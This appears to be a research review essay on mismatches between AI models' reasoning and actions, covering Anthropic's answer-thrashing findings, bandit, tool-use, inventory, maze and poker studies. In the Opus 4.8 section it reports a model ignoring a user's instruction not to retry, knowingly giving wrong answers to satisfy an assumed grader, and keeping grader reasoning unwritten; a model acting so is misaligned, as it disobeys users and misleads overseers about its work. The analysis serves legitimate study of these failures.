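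Training then strongly favors the single wrong attempt and discourages the 15 correct ones. The reward depends only on the answer, so an attempt that derives 24 and then boxes 48 gets the same reward as one whose working leads to 48.

This can start only if at least one attempt produces the answer 48. If all 16 produce 24, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. But 48 is twice 24, so a model could easily reach it once by mishandling a factor of two.

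This would also explain why the working stayed correct. The model multiplies numbers in many other training problems, where a wrong product usually means no reward. Learning to compute −12 × −2 as 48 would reduce its reward on those problems, while learning to answer 48 to this one problem would not.

Each 48 the model wrote may then have made another more likely, since the model predicts each token from the text before it. When Sinha and colleagues had models keep running totals, earlier errors raised the chance of new ones. Anthropic doesn't report testing whether this happened here.

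If Anthropic's explanation is right, training pulled the model toward a wrong answer even though it had worked out the correct one. This complicates the idea that models ignore a described error because developers have trained them to answer correctly. Training may instead pull models toward whichever answer earned reward, which for most questions is the correct one.

### Evidence from inside the model

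Anthropic examined the transcript with two tools. The first, an attribution graph, estimates how much each of the model's features contributed to a particular token and traces those contributions back through the model and the earlier text. Features are patterns of internal activity that researchers name after what they seem to represent. For the answer of 48, the graph led back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem.

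The second tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Anthropic applied it to a token from the problem statement. Its descriptions included references to a classic geometry problem and the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

Both results indicate that 48 was present before the model had written any working, which a slip in the multiplication would not explain. Anthropic also knew from the label that training had rewarded 48. Together, these facts make memorization by far the most likely explanation for this transcript.

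The evidence has gaps. Attribution graphs rely on approximations of the model, and a feature can contribute to an answer without deciding it. A more direct test would be to suppress the "say 48" feature and see whether the model then writes 24, but Anthropic doesn't report trying this. Anthropic also doesn't print the problem, so readers can't check whether 48 appears in it for an unrelated reason.

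The oracle's descriptions should be read with more caution, because the oracle is a language model and can write something plausible that goes beyond the activity it was given. Even an accurate description wouldn't show where Opus 4.6 learned the "standard answer", since a wrong solution on a website could produce the same activity as a wrong label. The only evidence linking the memorized answer to the reward is Anthropic's knowledge of the label.

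Another feature, which Anthropic associates with admitting to slips of speech or typing, was active in many thrashing transcripts. The model may internally represent 48 as a mistake while writing it, which would resemble the internal signs of unmentioned errors that Phan and colleagues found. But the feature may instead be responding to the many apologies for typing the wrong thing in these transcripts.

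One transcript also can't show how often a wrong label leads to thrashing. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare how often the model thrashes on correctly and incorrectly labeled problems.

### How often it happens

Anthropic saw thrashing while training both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It saw no distressed behavior of this kind in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6, and didn't expect it to arise appreciably often outside training. This fits the explanation, since users seldom pose the exact problems whose answers a model has memorized.

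In the April 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of transcripts. It was about 70% less common in Mythos Preview's training than in Opus 4.6's. If the 0.01% describes Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03%, or one in 3,000. Anthropic would need about 9,000 transcripts from pilot users with no cases to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence.

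The estimate covers episodes of thrashing, whether or not the final answer was wrong. In most of them, the model recovered and completed its task. Occasionally it gave up and submitted an empty result, such as an empty list. Transcripts that end like the triangle one must therefore be rarer than 0.01%.

On the other hand, the estimate probably leaves out cases where the model contradicts its own reasoning without visibly struggling. Anthropic describes thrashing as repeated, frustrated attempts by the model to correct itself. A model that derived 24, boxed 48 and moved on wouldn't fit that description, although it would earn the same reward on a mislabelled problem.

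The denominator also makes the behavior look rarer than it may be under the right conditions. If, for illustration, 1% of Opus 4.6's training transcripts involved a wrong label and all the thrashing happened in those, the model would have thrashed in about 3% of them.

Anthropic also changed its account of the cause after finding, in its work on Mythos Preview, that some episodes had nothing to do with wrong labels. *Answer Thrashing*, an online summary of these findings, describes two examples from the system card. In one, the model kept writing 81.0 mW although it had worked out that the answer was 405 or 810 mW. In the other, it kept writing `UseFieldNameByDefault` in some code instead of the intended name, `UseDefaultIfEmpty`.

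Anthropic now thinks that memorized sequences in general can cause thrashing, not just memorized answers. This might happen because the intended and unwanted versions start the same way. In the examples, both names begin with "Use", and both 81.0 and 810 begin with "81". If the unwanted version is more familiar, its continuation could become the most probable once the model has written the shared beginning. The model can't delete what it has written, so it can only comment on the mistake and try again, which takes it back to the same point.

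Anthropic doesn't explain the 70% drop. Mythos Preview may have been trained on fewer wrong labels, or it may have been better at recovering before a mistake became a loop. Anthropic also discusses thrashing as a possible welfare concern, partly because features associated with panic and frustration were active during some episodes.

### Reasoning and behavior in later models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes the model's reasoning faithfulness as "very high" and comparable to that of Mythos Preview. Faithfulness here means how accurately the reasoning reflects what the model goes on to do, not whether the reasoning caused it.

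Part of the evidence comes from an automated audit. Anthropic wrote about 1,300 scenario descriptions, largely by hand, covering attempts at misuse, opportunities for misconduct and routine use. Two investigator models each worked through all of them, for about 2,600 investigations per tested model. An investigator could write the system prompt, play the user, invent tool results and restart the conversation. A judge model then scored the tested model on several dozen qualities, including "unfaithful thinking", meaning private reasoning that would seriously surprise someone who had seen only the output.

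Anthropic reports that visibly unfaithful thinking fell by more than half between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The audit averages the judge's scores, which can go up to 10, so the drop could reflect fewer cases, milder ones or both, and can't be converted into a contradiction rate. The scenarios also test conduct much more than calculation, so even excellent scores are weak evidence about whether the model will give the number it has just derived as its final answer.

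Reasoning and behavior can also agree while both depart from an instruction, in which case comparing them would not reveal the problem. In internal use, Opus 4.8 sometimes kept retrying requests after a "Too Many Requests" error, although the user had told it not to. In its reasoning, it acknowledged the instruction but argued that following it would waste work, and then it kept retrying.

Anthropic found a different kind of mismatch when it reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from Opus 4.8's training. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's stated purpose. Sometimes it presented an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong, because of its assumptions about the grader. The 0.1% also includes several other behaviors, such as working out the scoring formula, so the model presented answers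 it had shown to be wrong in less than 0.1% of episodes.

In these cases the model chose to write the wrong answer, whereas in the triangle transcript it appeared unable to stop writing it. Wrong labels could plausibly encourage both behaviors. If the label is 48, a model that guesses the label and writes 48 on purpose earns the same reward as one that has memorized 48.

Anthropic says the speculation about graders didn't lead to more unwanted behavior overall. When Mythos Preview reviewed a draft of this assessment at Anthropic's request, it pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested for gaming the training process, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable. Anthropic has continued to report on the subject. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on reasoning about graders in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November.

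Some of this reasoning is never written down. Anthropic's analysis of Opus 4.8's internal activity suggested that the model had unwritten thoughts about graders in a small share of training episodes. Anthropic also reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, that the model doesn't always write down its reasoning about being graded.

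## Bandit games and tool use: correct reasoning, different action

In the triangle transcript, Claude worked out one number and wrote another. Models that play games or use software tools can similarly work out which action is best and then take a different one. This mismatch is harder to measure, because reasoning often supports an action without fully determining it.

### A rule for choosing among uncertain options

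In a bandit game, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. For example, the player may have several buttons and 50 presses, and each press pays a random amount around that button's fixed average. A player who always presses the button that has paid best so far may miss a better one that had a few unlucky results or was never pressed.

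The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule deals with this by adding a bonus for options with little evidence behind them:

$$\text{UCB}_i = \bar{r}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}$$

Here *r̄* is the average reward from option *i* so far, *n* is the number of times the player has chosen it, and *t* is the total number of choices. The player takes the option with the highest value. An untried option has an infinite value, so the rule tries everything once. This invented example shows a game after 20 presses:

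| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | UCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 12 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.31 |
| Blue | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Green | 2 | 0.30 | 1.73 | 2.03 |

Red has paid best so far, but the rule picks green, which has the lowest average and the fewest presses.

### Correct values, greedy choices

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) told Gemma2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to write down the UCB rule, compute each button's value and act on the results. The model played 64 games of 50 steps each. The researchers counted its written calculation as correct if it gave the right button the highest value, even if the numbers were off. They called an action optimal if it had the highest true value, and greedy if it had the highest value only among the buttons already tried. They use "knowing-doing gap" to mean that the model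 often calculates correctly but then doesn't take the optimal action.

The model's calculation was correct in 87% of cases according to the main text and 89% according to an appendix, but it took the optimal action after fewer than 25% of its correct calculations. The researchers report 58% greedy and 21% optimal actions, which they describe as shares of the correct calculations. These are more likely shares of all actions, because the row for correct calculations in their chart adds up to 87%. If so, the model took the greedy action after 67% of its correct calculations and the optimal one after 24%. The introduction gives a third figure for greedy actions, 64%.

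Once a player has tried every button, the greedy action and the optimal action are the same. An action can therefore count as greedy only while at least one button is untried, and the rule then always calls for an untried button. So in the typical error, the model wrote that some buttons had infinite value, or at least the highest value, and then pressed a familiar one, rather than failing to act on a close comparison such as 1.50 against 1.31. The error also repeats, because a model that never tries the remaining buttons is scored as greedy at every step.

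Another experiment supports this reading. When Schmied and colleagues made the models try every button at the start of the game, Gemma2 27B did almost as well as the UCB rule.

Following the rule also wasn't always the best way to earn reward. The standard instructions for these games are to maximize total reward over 50 steps, and exploration helps only if enough steps remain to use what it reveals. In games with 20 buttons, Gemma2 27B lost less reward under ordinary prompts than the UCB rule did. Although the model was told to follow the rule, its greedy choices may partly reflect the goal of maximizing reward.

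### What reinforcement learning changed

The researchers then trained the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma2 models by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning, with the game's payoffs as the reward. Both models lost less reward afterwards. In games with ten buttons, the share of buttons that the smaller model tried at least once rose by 12 percentage points after an initial fall. Adding a bonus of 1 during training each time the model tried a new button raised this share from 50% to 70%.

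Schmied and colleagues conclude that the training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they report the gap only for the 27-billion-parameter model without that training. More exploration should narrow the gap, since the greedy errors all involve untried buttons, but a model could learn to explore more without relying more on its calculations.

*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also aimed to narrow the gap with reinforcement learning. Its models draft a plan before they search scientific papers for the answer to a question. One reward applies to the plan and another to the steps that follow it. The trained models answered more efficiently without losing accuracy. But both rewards depend on a correct final answer, and neither measures whether the model followed its plan, so the efficiency gain isn't direct evidence that the gap narrowed.

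### Judging that a tool is needed, and using it

An agent with access to tools, such as a weather service or a database, has to decide when to use them. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. Some tasks required tools, some required none, and some combined both kinds, such as a question asking for the capital of France and today's weather there.

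Each model saw each task twice. One prompt asked it to mark every available tool as necessary or unnecessary, without doing the task. The other simply gave it the task and let it call tools. Comparing both responses with the tools the task really required gives four outcomes. The researchers summarize the mismatches as a directional gap:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{judged correctly, acted wrongly}) - P(\text{judged wrongly, acted correctly})$$

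A positive gap means that the model's judgment is better than its behavior. These are the results for the two versions of Qwen3-235B, in percent except for the gap, which is in percentage points:

| Tools required | Version | Both correct | Only judgment correct | Only action correct | Both wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | Instruct | 53.23 | 43.87 | 1.29 | 1.61 | +42.58 |
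| All steps | Thinking | 92.16 | 4.31 | 2.35 | 1.18 | +1.96 |
| Some steps | Instruct | 0.27 | 3.80 | 8.15 | 87.77 | −4.35 |
| Some steps | Thinking | 2.22 | 4.17 | 13.33 | 80.28 | −9.16 |
| None | Instruct | 6.28 | 1.76 | 38.94 | 53.02 | −37.18 |
| None | Thinking | 4.77 | 19.85 | 13.57 | 61.81 | +6.28 |

On tasks that required tools throughout, the instruct version acted wrongly in 45% of the cases it had judged correctly, compared with 4% for the thinking version. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the thinking stage, which they say turns correct judgments into tool calls. That is plausible, but the two versions were trained separately and may differ in other ways. Thinking is also not enough to ensure correct action, because DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, had the largest gap on these tasks, 44.51 points.

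On tasks that needed no tools, the thinking version judged correctly more often than the instruct version, but it still called a tool in 81% of the cases it had judged correctly. The judgments and the tool calls may be consistent, because the first prompt asked whether a tool was essential, and the second didn't tell the model to avoid inessential ones. A model could judge that it can translate a sentence unaided and still use a translation tool to be safe. Judging a tool essential and then not calling it is harder to reconcile.

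A model can also have a small gap and still make many errors. GPT-4o's gap on the mixed tasks was zero because each kind of mismatch occurred in 4.89% of cases. In 89.4% of cases, both its judgment and its actions were wrong.

The judgment was also not in the model's context when it acted, so the experiment compares two separate responses to the same task rather than testing whether the model follows its own judgment. A fairer test would ask the model to list the tools it needs and then do the task in the same conversation.

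### Separating a missed problem from a poor response

An agent that performs badly may have misread its situation, or read it correctly and responded badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tries to separate these failures with a simulated import business. For 26 weeks, a model orders stock while six hidden conditions change, including demand, port congestion and a supplier's reliability. The model sees only noisy signs of these conditions, such as ships' waiting times. It must explain each order in writing, and a judge model records which problems the explanation names.

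The researchers compare the model's costs with those of two programs. One keeps ordering up to a fixed stock level and ignores the signs. The other sees exactly what the model sees, uses Bayes' rule to estimate the hidden conditions, and picks the cheapest action over about 200 simulated futures. The skill score is

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{Bayes}}}$$

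In one run, the simple program spent $9,101, the Bayesian one spent $6,932 on average, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, which gives Claude a skill of 0.26. The knowing-doing rate is how often the business still ran out of stock in weeks when the model correctly named the problem. The last column shows how often it ran out in weeks when the model missed the problem.

| Model | Problems detected | Skill | Knowing-doing rate | Out of stock when problem missed |
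|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |

All four models detected most problems, usually in the week they began, but two of them did worse overall than a program that ignored the signs. This is good evidence that the ability to notice problems doesn't explain the differences in the models' performance.

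The knowing-doing rate is much weaker evidence of whether models act on what they write. Deb and Krishnan point out that a shortage may result from an order placed weeks earlier, and that the problems models notice tend to be more severe. A model can also avoid shortages by overspending, which may be why the two models with the lowest skill didn't have the highest rates.

A diagnosis such as "the port is congested" doesn't determine which order to place either. In the printed examples, the models' actions follow from their explanations. With no stock left, Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned that the 104 units already on their way were enough and ordered nothing. The plan was bad because those units were stuck behind the congestion Claude had diagnosed, but Claude carried it out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a two-week canal closure, then paid for protection that cost more than it was worth.

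Some of the supposed failures to act may have been sensible. GPT-5.4 never ordered an inspection in 63% of the runs in which quality had gone out of control. But at the simulated defect rate of 6%, inspecting an ordinary delivery of 20 units would rescue about 0.84 units, saving at most about $29 in repairs and missed sales, and an inspection costs $40.

The comparison with the Bayesian program isn't completely fair, because that program is given the true probabilities that problems will start, continue and end, while the models get only a verbal description. Part of the skill gap may therefore arise because the models lack information about how long congestion tends to last, rather than because they fail to act on their reasoning.

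### Moving reasoning from one decision to another

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how strongly reasoning controls an action by moving the reasoning to a different situation. The model, gpt-oss-20b, must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a maze on a 9 × 9 grid. At each step it sees the whole maze, writes its reasoning and moves left, right, up or down.

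The researchers took the prompt from one decision, A, added the beginning of the reasoning from another decision, B, in which the model had made a different move, and had the model choose immediately. Whether they included 10%, 50% or 90% of B's reasoning, the model gave B's move an average probability of 60% to 67% and A's move 13% to 16%. With 90% of the reasoning, B's move was the model's top choice in 68.9% of cases. When the prompt and the reasoning matched, the top choice agreed with the reasoning in 98.5% of cases.

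The model's action mostly followed the transplanted reasoning, even though the prompt showed a different situation. The prompt alone influenced the choice only weakly, since without any reasoning the model gave its eventual move an average probability of only 34%. Much of the early reasoning also describes the maze, so the transplanted text may have misled the model about where it was. Explicitly instructing the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the chosen move in only 5.8% of cases.

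The researchers also added a single sentence claiming that the correct move was the model's current second choice. When the model gave a probability below 70% to the move it would eventually make, its top choice always switched to the suggested one. At 95% or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the top choice in 9.6% of cases.

The "belief-action gap" in the title is a different measurement. Okcu and colleagues estimate from the model's internal activity where it believes it is, and from its moves how much it values each position. If *s* is a possible situation, *a* a move and *V* the estimated value of where the move leads, the gap for the chosen move *a\** is

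$$R = \max_a \mathbb{E}_s[V(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_s[V(s,a^*)]$$

In an invented illustration, the best move is worth 3.95 and the chosen one 2.47, a gap of 1.48. In the experiment, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning, which suggests that reasoning makes actions more consistent with beliefs. But the estimated values reflect the model's preferences poorly. They predicted only 29% of its moves without reasoning and 45% with it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

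The researchers also describe three decisions in which the model walked into a wall, although it correctly answered a separate question about whether that direction was blocked. These cases were picked from known failures, and as in the tool experiment, the model's answer wasn't part of the reasoning behind the move.

### Whether a calculation states a decision

Reasoning seems to control the action in the maze but not in the bandit game. This may be partly because the maze reasoning usually names a move before it ends, whereas Gemma's calculation in the bandit game gives a value for each button, and the model still has to compare the values and choose which button to press.

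The reply that Schmied and colleagues print shows Gemma calculating a value for each button and then not choosing one with the highest value. After 11 presses of only two buttons, it gave blue a value of 1.17, green 1.47 and all the untried buttons infinity, with a note that it would explore those later. It then wrote that green had the highest value and pressed green, explaining that the untried buttons were a priority but that green's value was "high enough to warrant another try".

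Gemma's action contradicts the values it calculated but matches its conclusion, which named green. The model failed to follow the stated step if that step is the calculation, but followed it exactly if it is the conclusion. The same ambiguity arose with Garcia's chains of thought, whose last line did not match the working.

I think the calculation should count as evidence of a decision here, because the prompt told the model to act on the values. The values and that instruction together rule out green, though they don't determine which untried button to press. Without that instruction, a list of values would be weaker evidence, since a player may have reasons to depart from the rule. A diagnosis of port congestion is weaker still, because it leaves open how much to order.

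A correct calculation followed by a different action doesn't show that the model decided on one button and pressed another. In the printed reply, the model made its error earlier, when it drew a conclusion from the values it had written. To find out how often each kind of error occurs, researchers would have to record the best option according to the written values, the option named in the conclusion, and the action. Schmied and colleagues report only the values and the action, so we can't tell from their figures whether the model drew the wrong conclusion or failed to act on the right one, a distinction that also matters in poker.

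## Poker: where the break between reasoning and action lies

In Texas Hold'em, players bet on hands made from two private cards and up to five shared ones. On each turn a player can fold, raise, call an earlier bet, or check if there is no bet to call. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported a knowing-doing gap in poker too. In one case, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that a ten and a three were a weak hand and that it should fold, but then it raised. A judge model scored how well actions matched reasoning on a scale from 0 to 2, and five models averaged between 1.53 and 1.88. Each average came from only 20 samples of reasoning, so a model that averaged 1.85 lost about three of 40 possible points.

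Such a score doesn't show where the mismatch arises. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separately tested whether a model's stated decision follows from its reasoning and whether its action matches that decision. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played 200 hands. Each model filled all four seats at its table, with a different prompt for each seat.

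### Equity, pot odds and the rule

A hand's equity is its chance of winning the pot. Suppose the pot holds *P* chips, a call costs *c*, and the player's equity is *e*. If there is no further betting, the average gain from calling is

$$eP - (1 - e)c$$

which is positive when

$$e > \frac{c}{P + c}$$

The right-hand side is called the pot odds. If a call costs 10 chips and the pot holds 50, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. A player with an equity of 0.42 gains 0.42 × 50 − 0.58 × 10 = 15.2 chips on average by calling.

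Wang turned this into a rule. The player folds if equity is below the pot odds, raises if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise calls. For each decision, a program estimated the true equity from 500 random simulations and applied the rule to get a reference action.

The rule is only a rough guide to good poker. Pot odds help a player choose between calling and folding, but they don't show whether raising is better than calling. When nobody has bet, a check costs nothing and the pot odds are zero, so the rule implies a raise with any equity above 0.05.

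### From the stated decision to the action

One prompt asked the model to reason step by step, write its decision on a separate line after the word "DECISION", and then give its action in a fixed format. Wang used two parsers to compare the action with the stated decision. One read the labelled line, and the other searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match.

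| Model | Inconsistent, free text | Readable, free text | Inconsistent, labelled line | Readable, labelled line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | – | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

DeepSeek returns its chain of thought separately from its answer, so the free-text parser found a decision in only three of its responses.

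The parser's last match is often not the model's decision. Suppose a model writes, "I should raise with this hand. If someone raises again, it would be best to call," and then raises. The parser records the decision as a call and counts a contradiction. Since the models almost never departed from the labelled decision, the 22–26% is probably close to the parser's error rate on the responses it could parse.

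The two Haiku figures may not come from the same responses. The width of the confidence interval around 0.7% fits a sample of about 1,900 decisions, which is the number in a later run with a more structured prompt. The interval around 26.4% fits fewer than 200. Part of the difference could come from the prompt. But Flash-Lite wasn't in the later run and shows nearly the same gap, so the parser remains the best explanation.

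Taking the last match is common when scoring multiple-choice tests. It works well if models use the phrase they were told to use, as most models in *ABCD* (2026) did in about 98% of outputs. When they don't, even finding an answer can be difficult. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching parser failed on 5.2% of Llama 3 3B's responses to easy science questions but on 47.4% of its responses to MMLU-Pro.

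The labelled line avoids this problem, but it also makes agreement easy, because it comes just before the action and the model only has to repeat one word. The model may also have settled on the action long before it writes the line, in which case the line could predict the action very well without causing it. In their maze experiment, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 99.87% of the 753 decisions where the text contained an explicit commitment, the preference had settled before the model wrote the commitment, typically about 520 tokens earlier.

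### From the reasoning to the stated decision

To test the other link, Wang ran Haiku for another 150 hands with a prompt that required labelled lines for equity, pot odds, the rule and the decision. The prompt supplied the wording of the rule, so the model only had to copy it. In one response, Haiku gave an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. The threshold for raising was 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217, well below the equity. Haiku copied the rule correctly but decided to call, and did so, on the grounds that raising wasn't justified with a marginal hand against several opponents.

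The stated decision contradicts the stated rule, but the action matches the decision. A test that compared only the decision and the action would count the response as consistent. Gemma made the same kind of error in the bandit game when it chose the green button.

Haiku produced 1,928 readable responses, and 62.1% of its decisions matched the reference action. Of the 731 that didn't, 653 had all four lines. Wang sorted these by cause and repeated the test with DeepSeek-Reasoner:

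| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with all four lines | 653 | 466 |
| Bad inputs | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Misapplied rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline | 28.8% | 40.1% |
| Misapplied rule, as a share of all readable decisions | 11.3% | 3.1% |

An error counted as a bad input if the stated equity differed from the simulated value by more than 0.15. Borderline cases were close to one of the rule's thresholds. Only the misapplied rules are clear contradictions, because a model that underestimates its equity and folds may be following the rule.

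The misapplication count includes only decisions that differed from the reference action, so it depends on whether that action is right. Wang argues that the figures don't depend on this, since they compare the model's decision with its own numbers and rule, but that is true only of each individual comparison. If Haiku had stated an equity of 0.42 and called when the true equity was 0.20, the call would have contradicted its stated rule but matched the reference action, so it wouldn't have been counted. The 11.3% is therefore probably too low as a contradiction rate.

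### Why the errors ran towards caution

In 217 of its 218 misapplications (99.5%), Haiku was overcautious, calling, checking or folding when the rule implied a raise. Most of these decisions weren't close, as the stated equity exceeded the threshold for raising by 0.19 on average, and by more than 0.10 in 72% of cases. Haiku often justified them with phrases such as "marginal strength" or "a weak hand".

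Wang reasons that a model unable to compare the numbers would err about equally often in each direction. But this rule implies a raise very often, and when it does, every possible error is a cautious one. The 99.5% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the rule implied each action, which Wang doesn't report.

The bias toward caution is probably still real. If the rule had implied a fold in just 10% of the decisions and Haiku had misapplied it there at its overall rate, it would have wrongly played on about 22 times. All but one of its 218 misapplications were overcautious.

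Some of the caution may have been good poker. The 218 cases include checks, and a player who checks with an equity of 0.24 when nobody has bet exceeds the rule's threshold by 0.19, the average margin. Checking is reasonable with such a hand, which is ordinary at a table of four, where the average equity is 0.25. Even with a better hand, raising can be worse than calling. Against a single opponent who always calls, a player with an equity of 0.42 loses an average of 0.16 chips for every extra chip bet. Haiku had several opponents in the printed example, which makes a raise more attractive, but opponents who call a raise tend to have strong hands.

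In other studies, caution varied between models. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) estimated that, in a betting task with colored boxes, GPT and Gemini models were more risk-averse than people, while Claude and DeepSeek were strongly risk-seeking. *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* (Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues) had models write poker-playing programs and found that those by lower-ranked models tended to play more defensively.

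### Telling the model to apply the rule

If Haiku understood the rule but was overriding it, a firmer instruction should help. Wang added an instruction to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about hand quality, and to raise whenever the equity exceeded the threshold, "even with a weak-looking hand". Two seats used this prompt and two used the original for 150 hands.

Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and the share of decisions that matched the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. These changes largely overlap, because every misapplication is by definition a mismatch with the reference action. The intervals suggest there were about 1,200 decisions per prompt, so the drop in misapplications is too large to be chance, even allowing for the similarity of decisions within a hand. Of the remaining misapplications, 96.4% were overcautious.

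So Haiku could apply the rule in many cases where it otherwise wouldn't have. It's less clear that the original behavior was a failure to follow instructions. The original prompt, as Wang prints it, required the model to write out the rule but never explicitly required it to obey. It also described the model as an expert whose goal was to accumulate chips, and an expert might reasonably treat such a crude rule as advice. The new prompt made the rule binding and described the exact error to avoid, and either change could explain the improvement.

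Supplying a rule didn't seem to help the models in the main experiment, but the scores can't show whether they followed it. One seat received a rule based on pot odds and had to answer without any written reasoning. In that seat, Haiku matched the reference action 54.6% of the time, compared with 53.1% with a minimal prompt and 61.0% with step-by-step reasoning. Flash-Lite scored 49.3% with the rule, its lowest score of the four prompts. However, this version of the rule told the model to "call or raise" if its equity exceeded the pot odds. A model that always called in such cases would follow the rule perfectly but miss the reference action whenever that was a raise.

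### A different pattern in DeepSeek-Reasoner

DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in only 3.1% of its readable decisions. About 38% of its responses were unreadable, usually because the model stopped before writing the labelled lines, but these are unlikely to explain why its rate was lower than Haiku's. To match Haiku's rate overall, DeepSeek would have had to misapply the rule in about a quarter of the unreadable responses, eight times its rate in the readable ones.

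DeepSeek is a reasoning model, so it could work through the comparison at length before it wrote the four lines. This fits several of the earlier experiments, in which reasoning models followed rules better. But Wang didn't run DeepSeek with its reasoning turned off, and the model differs from Haiku in many other ways.

DeepSeek may also have been cautious in a way that the test doesn't count. It estimated equity slightly less accurately than Haiku, and four-fifths of its larger errors were underestimates. A model inclined to play safe can understate its equity, then call or fold while still following the rule. The test counts a contradiction only when the model ignores the rule.

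The two models' results differ so much that the 11.3% shouldn't be treated as typical. The study has one author and covers one game, and Haiku and Flash-Lite are small models; newer ones perform better. The finding about parsers depends much less on the choice of model, because the same mistake can occur wherever a program infers a decision from free text.

### Using beliefs about an opponent

In Wang's test, the model writes down everything it needs for the decision. Strategic games usually also require a belief about what an opponent will do. Suppose move A earns 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while move B earns 3 and 5 respectively. A player who thinks the opponent will play A 70% of the time should play A, which earns 4.8 points on average versus 3.6 for B.

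*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested whether models choose the move that their beliefs imply. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b played repeated games with two moves against an opponent who chose between them with fixed, hidden probabilities. The models saw the payoffs and the history, and replied with a single letter. The researchers estimated the models' beliefs both from internal activity and by asking the models for the opponent's probabilities in a separate prompt.

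Choosing the best move according to the internal belief would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. The researchers report the same pattern for stated beliefs. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance from random to optimal play, but acting on its internal beliefs would have covered almost all of the rest.

The 95% comes from comparing the probabilities that a model gave to both moves, so a model that gave the better move a probability of 99% would still count as having room for improvement. The models therefore didn't necessarily choose the wrong move in 95% of games. The 34.4% is a better guide to the size of the problem.

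Many of the failures also had nothing to do with the opponent. When payoffs are random, about half of such games have one move that is better whatever the opponent does. In Sobotka and colleagues' example, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A model that plays A there has failed to compare the payoffs, whatever it believes about the opponent. Llama also tended to choose the letter A, even when the researchers listed B first.

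The closest test of whether models follow a stated belief was to write the model's internal belief into the prompt. This changed the models' moves considerably and reduced Llama's preference for the letter A, but it didn't consistently raise payoffs. So the models responded to the belief but didn't reliably draw the right conclusion from it.

GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, did better. It would have gained from following its own stated beliefs in only 8.5% of games with two moves, but in 28.1% of games with three. Two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly lacked the preference for particular letters, but Sobotka and colleagues don't report the payoff comparison for them.

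*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) ran a similar test on three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters in five games, including two simple forms of poker. The models chose a best move for their stated belief 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random moves. In some games, a model made the same move whatever the situation. Excluding the cases where this happened most, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo was 4 points below chance.

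Each belief came from a separate prompt that described the opponent as unexploitable. The prompt for the move left out that description, so a model could have assumed a different kind of opponent when it moved. As in the tool experiment, the stated belief wasn't in the model's context when it acted.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's stated probabilities with its decisions without assuming the model's preferences. The researchers asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and separately for a medical decision. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% probability but treats one group more often, and more of that group turn out to be ill. Its decisions must then reflect information that the 30% leaves out. The researchers found such discrepancies, but these were small for the strongest models.

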